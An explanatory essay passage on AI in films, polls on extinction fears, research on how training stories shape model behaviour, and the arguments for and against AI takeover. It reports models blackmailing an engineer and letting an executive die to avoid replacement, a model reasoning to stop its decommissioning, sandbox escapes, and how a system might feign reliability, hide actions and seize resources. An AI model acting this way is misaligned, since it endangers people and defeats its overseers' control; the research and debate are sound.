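A film can also matter by affecting one powerful viewer. In June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he takes for a game. The computer can't distinguish the game from a real war and nearly launches America's nuclear missiles. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot to his advisers a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. A week later, Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

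Historians can trace the steps from *WarGames* to policy more closely than any survey can, but they can't tell what Reagan would have done without the film. He also responded to the break-in in the story rather than to the machine that nearly starts a war by itself. The film only prompted the question, which Vessey then put to people who knew about the computers. Its writers had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer who had been warning about insecure military computers since the 1960s, so the film brought Reagan an expert's warning that he had apparently not heard from the experts.

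More recent officials have used films as shorthand, as the students in Budapest did. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) quotes General Paul Selva, who in 2016 was the second most senior officer in the US armed forces. He spoke that year of a "Terminator conundrum", the problem of knowing what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made faster decisions, even if those decisions were bad.

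Reynolds worries that this language distracts from ordinary military uses of AI, such as sorting the data behind decisions about targets. It may also encourage an arms race, because no country wants its rivals to have Terminators when it has none. A frightening film might then lead a government to build the weapon sooner. But the quotations don't show that films changed either man's mind. Both may have picked a familiar name for a worry they already had.

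### How many people think AI could end humanity?

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about their fears of AI in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation posts. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

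The question behind the 73% total asked how concerned people were, not whether they expected disaster. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction could reasonably be very concerned about it. The question also used the words "could potentially", so people only had to accept that a threat was possible, which is closer to what Vicsek and Pinter call imagination.

A poll that Public First carried out for Politico from 13 to 15 September came closer to asking about probability. The headline figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combines quite different opinions. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity and 46% saw a large or moderate risk, which adds up to the same 63%. Another 15% saw a small risk, and only 7% saw none.

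In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. If people took their fears straight from *The Terminator*, you would expect the opposite. Even so, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll report from 18 September, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

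### Films, news or experience?

The timing of changes in opinion gives some clue to their cause. Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in early August 2023. It has barely changed since, and was again 52% in June 2026.

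Films are a poor explanation for a 14-point rise in concern in under eight months, because people had known about HAL and Skynet for decades. A new *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain opened in July 2023, but one film is unlikely to have changed so many minds within weeks. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before the December survey. Over the following months, millions of people tried it, and the news filled with stories about AI, including the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The news coverage and people's own use of AI both fit the timing, and Pew's data don't separate their effects. The question was also about daily life, so the extra concern may have been about jobs or cheating at school rather than extinction.

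Political differences are even harder to blame on films. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023 that AI would wipe out humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% for liberals, while for conservatives it was 44%. Both groups grew up with much the same films, so liberals probably changed their minds because of the news they follow, the politicians they trust, or their view of the companies that make AI.

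News doesn't always have a visible effect either. Coxon's widely read warning came out between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, but the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed, and was 53% in September. Perhaps people who hear about extinction don't connect it with their daily lives, or perhaps those who paid attention to the warning were already worried.

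Using AI does not reliably make people less afraid of it. In the Delaware survey, 63% of people who used voice assistants such as Siri supported developing AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't, but people who already liked AI may have been more likely to try one. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans' views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI. Working in technology makes little difference either. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

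Direct experience may matter most when AI affects people's livelihoods. In a June 2026 discussion of its polling, The Argument noted that voters opposed a ban on automation for most industries, but not for software engineering or manufacturing, the two that AI had already affected most. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so people rely on what others tell them about it. Much of that comes from journalists, who have illustrated reports on autonomous weapons with pictures of the Terminator, so people who have never seen the film may still have seen its robot in the news.

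## Can stories about evil AI change how AI systems behave?

Films seem to have only a modest effect on what people believe about AI, but AI systems now learn from stories about AI too. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude run on language models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing from the internet, books and other sources. That writing includes plot summaries of *The Terminator*, short stories about murderous computers, and essays warning that AI will turn on its makers.

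A model that learns to continue all this text also learns how AI characters tend to behave in it. If a developer tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may act like those characters. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. If it happens, writing down fears about AI makes AI slightly more dangerous.

### The blackmail test

The best-known example comes from a test of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Researchers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company, according to the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. They gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon take it offline and replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for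 its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers and called the behaviour "agentic misalignment". Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

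The researchers wrote that in these situations they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". When Claude Opus 4 had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers". So the percentages don't indicate how often an AI would blackmail someone in a real office. It is still odd that models from rival companies so often chose blackmail.

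### Anthropic's explanation

A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have encouraged blackmail by mistake. Training meant to make the model more capable might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

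Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail happened largely because the test differed from the models' safety training. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, in which a person asks for something and the model replies. In the blackmail test, the model was working by itself with an email account. The researchers suggest that it treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued the story by acting as an AI character in it probably would.

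In one test of this idea, the researchers changed the AI's name in a different scenario, where the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that the safety training had partly taught the model how Claude behaves, rather than how any AI should behave. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name explains only some of the misbehaviour.

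The researchers also had a model write fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A model trained on this fiction before some ordinary chat training misbehaved significantly less than a model not trained on the stories. The largest improvement of this kind came from combining stories with documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts. With this combination, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

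Training on examples of ethical reasoning, without fiction, was also effective. Thousands of examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in similar scenarios only reduced the average rate of misbehavior across three tests from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers did even better with a small set of chats in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Anthropic has used these methods on every new Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests.

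A model can score zero on a test and still misbehave in other situations, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came close to zero on blackmail after Anthropic trained it on scenarios much like the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training scenarios. The results from training on the stories and the advice are more reassuring because that material resembled the test so little.

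### Changing what goes into pretraining

Anthropic's researchers started with models that had already been trained on the internet's stories about AI. Measuring the effect of those stories requires training one model with them and another without. Tice and colleagues did this on a small scale, with several versions of a language model that has 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Each version cost about $35,000 to train.

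One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a keyword list to remove most text about AI, including mentions of characters like HAL 9000. This cut about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two further versions got the ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One version's added documents described AIs misbehaving, and the other's described AIs behaving well when the stakes were high.

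The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the models had learned anything more general. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any safety training.

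| Text about AI in training | Matched questions | Unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra negative text raised misaligned choices by six points on the matched questions and made no difference on the others. Tice and colleagues didn't train each version several times, so some of those six points may be chance. The positive text had a much larger effect, which carried over to questions that none of the documents had covered. It also worked better than removing text about AI, so developers wouldn't have to remove frightening stories from their training data.

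The positive effect also survived later training. Tice and colleagues put all the models through the same chat and safety training, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with the positive documents chose the misaligned action on 9% of the matched questions, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained with extra negative text also did better than the ordinary one, at 21%. Perhaps including more examples of bad behaviour early on makes that behaviour easier to train out later.

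Negative text can still do harm. When the researchers added a smaller amount of it only near the end of pretraining, misaligned choices on the matched questions rose to between 67% and 74%. After safety training, they were still at 42% or 43%, compared with 34% for ordinary text. The effect therefore depends heavily on when the text appears in training.

These experiments also tested more than the effect of fiction. The added documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news articles and lectures. The keyword filter removed AI safety researchers' warnings as well as stories about evil robots. The results therefore leave open the possibility that researchers' warnings about superintelligence influenced the models more than fiction did. Tice and colleagues also tried training on fiction alone, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has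 a loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about AI in high-stakes situations. They suspect that too much of a novel is scenery and plot, or that such a small model can't apply the lesson of a gentle story to a dangerous decision.

### Did evil AI stories cause the blackmail?

Anthropic's public claim about why Claude attempted blackmail went further than its experiments support. Leistner reports in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* that the company wrote on X that it believed "the original source of the behaviour" was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. But Kutasov and colleagues never removed that text to see whether the blackmail stopped. They added stories about AI behaving well, saw less blackmail, and inferred that stories about evil AI had been part of the problem. The added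 stories could have reduced blackmail even if stories about evil AI hadn't caused it.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical essay, questions "hyperstition", the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to create it. The author accepts that models pick up behaviour from characters in their training text, but doubts that the characters have to be AIs. The internet is full of stories in which one person blackmails another, and the test set up an obvious blackmail plot. The company emails revealed an affair, a detail that a story would include only if somebody were going to use it. Claude may therefore have been imitating a desperate employee rather than a fictional AI such as HAL.

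Later research makes this alternative more plausible. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories that contained no AI. In 100 of them, a helpful person starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The researchers then had the model chat with users about everyday matters such as medicine, cooking and home safety. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations where the user insulted it.

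The same researchers trained a model on stories about helpful people who had one odd habit and dismissive people who had another. The model picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of films, but if it is, HAL, which is polite and useful until the crew plan to disconnect it, should be a worse influence than the Terminator.

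The gap in safety training and the stories cause the misbehaviour together. The gap leads the model to fall back on its pretraining, where the stories are a source of bad behaviour. Both are needed, so Anthropic could reduce the misbehaviour by working on either. In one experiment, its researchers kept the users' requests in the safety training the same but added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools the model could supposedly use. The model improved faster on the misbehaviour tests, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

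The model may instead have been pursuing a goal, which would be more worrying. *Teaching Claude Why* includes the reasoning of a model whose goal was to serve American interests. The model noted that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so" and concluded that it had to prevent the decommissioning. This reasoning fits instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. A model could have copied the reasoning from a story or worked it out from the goal and the emails, and the transcript would look the same in both cases.

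Kutasov and colleagues doubt that later training gave Claude a drive of this kind. When they trained several models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, misbehaviour kept falling. But they used only tasks designed to make the model harmless, so their experiment can't rule out that rewards for finishing difficult work, such as programming, had taught Claude to push past any obstacle.

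The small model trained on almost no text about AI is the closest thing to a direct test. It chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, by 14 percentage points on the matched questions and 18 on the others. This is good evidence that existing text about AI does some harm. But the filtered model still chose that action 31% and 22% of the time, so the text can't be the whole explanation. Some of those remaining choices may be confusion, since a model that understood nothing would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. A model that small can't carry out a task like the blackmail test, so nobody knows how much the same filtering would have changed Claude.

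### When a fear feeds the danger

These experiments suggest that stories about evil AI can be one cause of a real hazard, although sceptics who trace the fear of AI to old stories usually mean that the fear is groundless. An AI system with access to a company's email that threatens an engineer puts the engineer at risk whether it is imitating a film or protecting a goal.

The evidence doesn't show that writers should stop describing dangerous AI, although some people drew that conclusion from Anthropic's post. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, a model trained on all the frightening text and some good examples behaved far better than a model trained on hardly any text about AI. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, which would be hard to write without mentioning the harm. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* also argues that if a company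 knew its training text was dangerous and used it anyway, the company would be to blame, not the novelists who wrote the text.

Better stories can fix only the part of the problem that stories caused. The essay argues that a superintelligence wouldn't need Skynet to give it the idea of seizing power. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe that good stories would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

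## What is the argument for extinction, and where is it disputed?

A superintelligence could have reasons to seize power even if nobody had written a story about machines doing so. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system that planned well might try to get them whatever its makers had built it to do. Most versions of the argument for extinction rest on this idea. I. J. Good explained in 1965 how machines might far surpass people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014) how the goals of such machines would relate to their intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drew the bleakest conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they argued that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone.

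Set out step by step, the argument has six premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Somebody will build one and give it the power to act in the world.
3. Its goals may not be the ones its makers intended.
4. Most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and to resist correction.
5. If it came into conflict with people, it could win.
6. People would then die out, or would permanently lose control of their future.

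Because the premises use the words "may" and "could", they show only that a catastrophe is possible, which many critics accept. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain once somebody builds a superintelligence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) gave each step of a similar argument a probability, which makes it easier to see where people disagree.

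### The intelligence explosion

Good observed that designing machines is itself intellectual work. If a machine did all intellectual work better than any person, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. This runaway form of recursive self-improvement is called an intelligence explosion. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, but, as Klainerman points out, only if people could still control it.

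Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that better AI leads to further improvements in AI, because it helps engineers write software and design chips and attracts investors who pay for more chips. They think the process may already have begun, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the risk of extinction above 10%, wrote that self-improvement "is happening faster than we thought", according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

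But self-improvement could speed up or slow down, depending on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose an AI system becomes 10% better at research and uses this to find a further improvement of 12%, then one of 14.4%. Progress speeds up with every round. If the second improvement is instead 8%, the third 6.4%, and so on, the system never becomes twice as good as it was at the start.

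The philosopher David Thorstad thinks improvements to AI get harder to make. In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest replies to that hypothesis, he argues that researchers generally find the easy ideas first. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. An AI system might think of a thousand experiments in a minute, but it would still have to wait for somebody to run them or for a factory to make the chips.

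Chips nevertheless kept improving for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. An AI company could add researchers much faster by running more copies of its software. It is unclear whether the extra copies would outpace the growing difficulty of making further improvements. The history of chips doesn't answer this, because chip companies could add researchers only by hiring them.

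The argument for extinction can also work without an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith puts little weight on one. If AI improved slowly and steadily, it could still eventually surpass people, though they would have more time to notice and fix problems. Thorstad's objection therefore does more to weaken the premise that a superintelligence could win than the premise that people can build one.

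### Can AI invent new concepts?

Klainerman, the mathematician whose sceptical essay appeared in October 2026, doubts that AI can keep improving itself without people. He accepts that some systems improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own coding software and keeps the changes that do well on programming tests. But people designed the tests and set the objective. Klainerman compares this with the effort to make a living cell from simple chemicals. After seventy years, biologists can produce many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another.

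Klainerman's deeper objection concerns originality. Developers train AI systems to score well on a preset objective, such as predicting the next word. He asks what objective would have led a machine to discover calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics, since each changed what scientists were trying to explain.

Klainerman knew how good AI had become at mathematics when he wrote this. On 8 September 2026, the day of Coxon's resignation, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds more AI-written papers, including work on the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. The objection that AI can't solve problems that have defeated the best human minds no longer holds.

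These results don't answer Klainerman's own objection, because he thinks proving theorems is the less important part of mathematics. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI may produce many more proofs like Abel's without producing a theory like Galois's. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls this forecast irresponsible, but mathematicians will soon be able to check it.

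There are two reasons to doubt that his objection shows people are safe. Natural selection favored only traits that helped our ancestors survive and have children, yet it produced brains capable of inventing calculus, so selecting for a simple objective can produce abilities that aren't part of it. A system may also be dangerous without being able to found a new science. Carlsmith's argument requires only a system that plans, understands how power works, and outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy.

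### "AI as Normal Technology"

Even a very capable system would do little harm if nobody let it act. In 2021, Carlsmith thought there was a 20% chance that companies would have no strong reason to build systems that plan and pursue objectives, because collections of specialised tools might do the same work. The use of thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that this doubt has faded considerably.

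Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a stronger objection in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and people have to reorganise their work around them. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption wherever mistakes can kill people.

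They also think people who make the usual argument confuse intelligence with power. In their view, an AI system gets important work only after proving reliable at less important work, so people would probably catch a system with bad goals long before it ran anything important. Companies can also limit what a system has access to, monitor it and keep a way to shut it down. These precautions can work even if nobody knows how to give AI the right goals.

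Carlsmith argues that a system that understood its situation might behave well for years, because open misbehaviour would get it caught, and then misbehave once it had a good chance of success. A long record of reliable work would therefore not distinguish a trustworthy system from one that was waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem and think developers can learn to detect it.

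Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run most hospitals or power grids. But AI companies have adopted their own coding agents quickly, and their industry is the one where an intelligence explosion would begin. The escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 also showed that a system can sometimes reach real computers that nobody meant it to access.

### Would it want the wrong things?

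Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal", a final goal being something an agent pursues for its own sake. It is a reply to people who doubt that a brilliant machine could have a stupid or cruel goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it should give up chess and help the poor.

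The thesis concerns only what is possible in principle. Carlsmith notes that high intelligence and decent goals might still tend to go together in practice. The thesis rules out the idea that a clever enough machine must be kind, but it is not evidence that real machines will have bad goals.

That evidence would have to come from how developers make AI. They choose between systems by how each one behaves, and they don't directly control or fully understand what goals a system pursues. Two systems with different goals may behave identically in every test. Carlsmith thought it quite possible that careful training would solve the problem, but put a 40% probability on safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still be tempted to use.

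### Would it want power?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot that has to fetch the coffee. The robot can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody gave it the goal of survival. More money and computing power would also help with many tasks. A planning system also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would then no longer work towards the old one.

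Carlsmith considers AI different from other dangerous technology because a system that sought power would work against every attempt to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it up.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejects this argument. In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans evolved an urge to dominate because status in our ancestors' groups brought food and mates, and that AI systems have no reason to inherit this urge because they have no such history. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and adds that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely be clever enough to understand what its makers meant.

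But the robot in Russell's example has a reason to keep people away from its off switch even though it has no urge to dominate anyone. When Russell raised this point in an online debate in 2019, LeCun replied that engineers would build in safeguards and correct the machine's objectives as problems appeared. He may be right, but with this reply he no longer denies that a planning system would have reasons to seek power, and instead relies on people to remove those reasons in time.

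Pinker's second point also has a problem, because someone can understand what another person wants without wanting it too, as a con artist may understand a victim's wishes perfectly.

LeCun and Pinker have a stronger case if they mean that many goals give only weak reasons to seek power. A system that has to translate one page will finish in seconds and would gain nothing by taking over a power station. The danger is greatest with open-ended goals that take years to achieve, such as making a company as profitable as possible. People's choices about what to build will determine how many powerful systems have goals like that.

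### Could it win?

People who think a superintelligence would win often point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because we are cleverer, not stronger. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but not conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no control over how humans evolved, whereas people can decide a great deal about how they build AI.

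He lists what a system that wanted power would need to do to gain it. It would have to hide its actions, break through the computer defences of its time, and get hold of money and computing power. It might also have to get people to do physical work by paying, persuading or threatening them. Laboratories and chip factories are slow to build and hard to hide. And a machine that outperforms any one person doesn't necessarily outperform all of humanity, which would have AI systems of its own. But copies of an AI system could coordinate far better than people do, and a disease that killed their opponents would not harm them.

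People might also learn from smaller disasters. Nuclear accidents led some countries, including the United States, to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have largely refrained from cloning humans. If an AI system stole money or seized part of a power grid, governments might respond with bans that seem unthinkable today. Carlsmith thinks this could well be enough, if AI improves slowly enough for people to learn from one failure before the next.

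Yudkowsky and Soares don't think they need to explain how a superintelligence would win. They compare the situation to chess, where an amateur playing a strong program can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. Critics answer that chess has fixed rules and that a prediction is very hard to test when it doesn't specify any steps.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay written for the magazine Noema after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues insist that a case for extinction must explain the steps leading to it. They argue that when one species has driven another to extinction, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that intelligence was not the deciding factor. For example, early land plants helped cause a mass extinction in the Devonian period by altering the atmosphere,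 killing off many animals that were presumably more intelligent than plants.

Richards and colleagues also argue that AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people provide all its resources. It would stop working without miners, shipping crews, chip makers and power station staff. A superintelligence would know this, so it would want to keep people alive, just as people need to preserve the plants that produce oxygen. It could do without people only after somebody had automated the entire supply chain. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, because robots improve much more slowly than software. Every major step towards it would give people a chance to see the danger growing and intervene.

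This is one of the better objections, and most of it still holds. The essay describes the AI of 2023 as easily fooled and prone to failures of logic. AI has since overcome much of that, but the essay didn't rely on those weaknesses, because it assumed for the sake of argument that somebody would build a superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas even argued later in 2023 that AI with general intelligence had already arrived. At the end of 2026, AI still depends on people for its chips and electricity.

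But companies have commercial reasons to pass the checkpoints quickly, since each one also lowers their costs. Samuel Butler saw the same difficulty in 1863, when he wrote that machines would treat us well only as long as they needed us. A system also wouldn't have to attack early, because it could wait until people had automated the factories, or encourage them to do so. Richards and colleagues suggest countering manipulation with training and software, much as companies teach their staff to spot fraudulent emails. That may work against today's scams, but it is a weak defence against a system that understands people better than they understand themselves.

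A superintelligence could defeat humanity without killing everyone, so the argument for extinction needs an additional step. It might kill people because they threatened its plans or used resources it wanted, provided it had the physical means.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step happening by 2070, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. His premises differ slightly from the six above. The last two columns of the table replace his estimates for the two steps he rated at 40% with invented numbers, to show how the result changes.

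| Step | Carlsmith | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful planning systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 10% |
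| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six together** | **5%** | **21%** | **0.3%** |

He multiplied the six probabilities: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05. The probability falls to 52% after the first two steps, 21% after the third and 14% after the fourth. The final 5% is the chance of an existential catastrophe, so the chance of extinction would be lower.

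Someone who shares four of Carlsmith's six estimates can therefore end up at 21% or 0.3%, a more than sixtyfold difference. Carlsmith's own estimate also varied. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for every step, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. He explained why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had given powerful planning systems a 65% chance of existing by 2070. If they do exist, the 5% becomes about 8%, so his numbers implied that he would look at machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion and feel about 92% sure that everything would be fine. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that. He concluded that he had been wrong because his numbers didn't match what he believed, not because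 he had found a new argument.

### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce a low number almost regardless of the subject. Six steps that each seem 80% likely have a combined probability of only 26%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump cleared four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

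Yudkowsky sees three mistakes in forecasts of this kind. People don't adjust their estimates for later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. If Trump had already won four rounds, he was clearly stronger than Silver had thought, and so more likely to win the fifth. People also forget that there may be other routes to the same result. And they avoid probabilities close to 100%, so every step they add lowers the final estimate.

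All three could have affected Carlsmith's estimate. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, the world is probably bad at controlling AI. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low". He used only three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought it would be more natural to multiply the chances of success, because many things need to go right for people to survive.

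Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. He described his figure as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He also redid the argument in three steps and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He warned that using fewer steps can hide how many separate things have to happen.

Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates on another subject Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that he had estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. He wanted to see how well the method had worked in more cases before anyone called it a fallacy. The forecaster Nuño Sempere similarly objects, in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023), that when carefully breaking an event into steps gives a low probability, people worried about AI tend to consider only that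 the method may be biased. The event may instead depend on many things going wrong. Sempere leans towards this second explanation, and notes that causing a big catastrophe and then causing extinction are distinct steps.

Despite Silver's mistake, multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. His example shows how hard those assumptions are to imagine. An estimate with only one step has the same difficulty, because it still depends on those assumptions even though no one has written them down.

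### Losing control without a takeover

Carlsmith's figure leaves out catastrophes in which no AI system seeks power against its makers' wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how one could happen. Its premise is that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and you can pay for it because somebody needs your work. Pay for human labour has made up about 60% of the American economy for more than a century. People also influence events deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed matters more, though it is easy to overlook because people have always been needed.

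AI could remove that need without any sudden jump in its abilities. A company that has people check every decision may lose out to one that lets AI decide. It takes years to train a person and very little time to copy a program. Young people who expect AI to do a job have less reason to learn it, which makes AI more likely to do that job. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax. Companies that profit from these changes could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, so that each change makes the others harder to stop.

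Gradual disempowerment could end in extinction even if no AI ever tried to kill anyone. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay comfortable and may even become richer, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the more extreme outcome, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, because businesses run by AI outbid them or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on.

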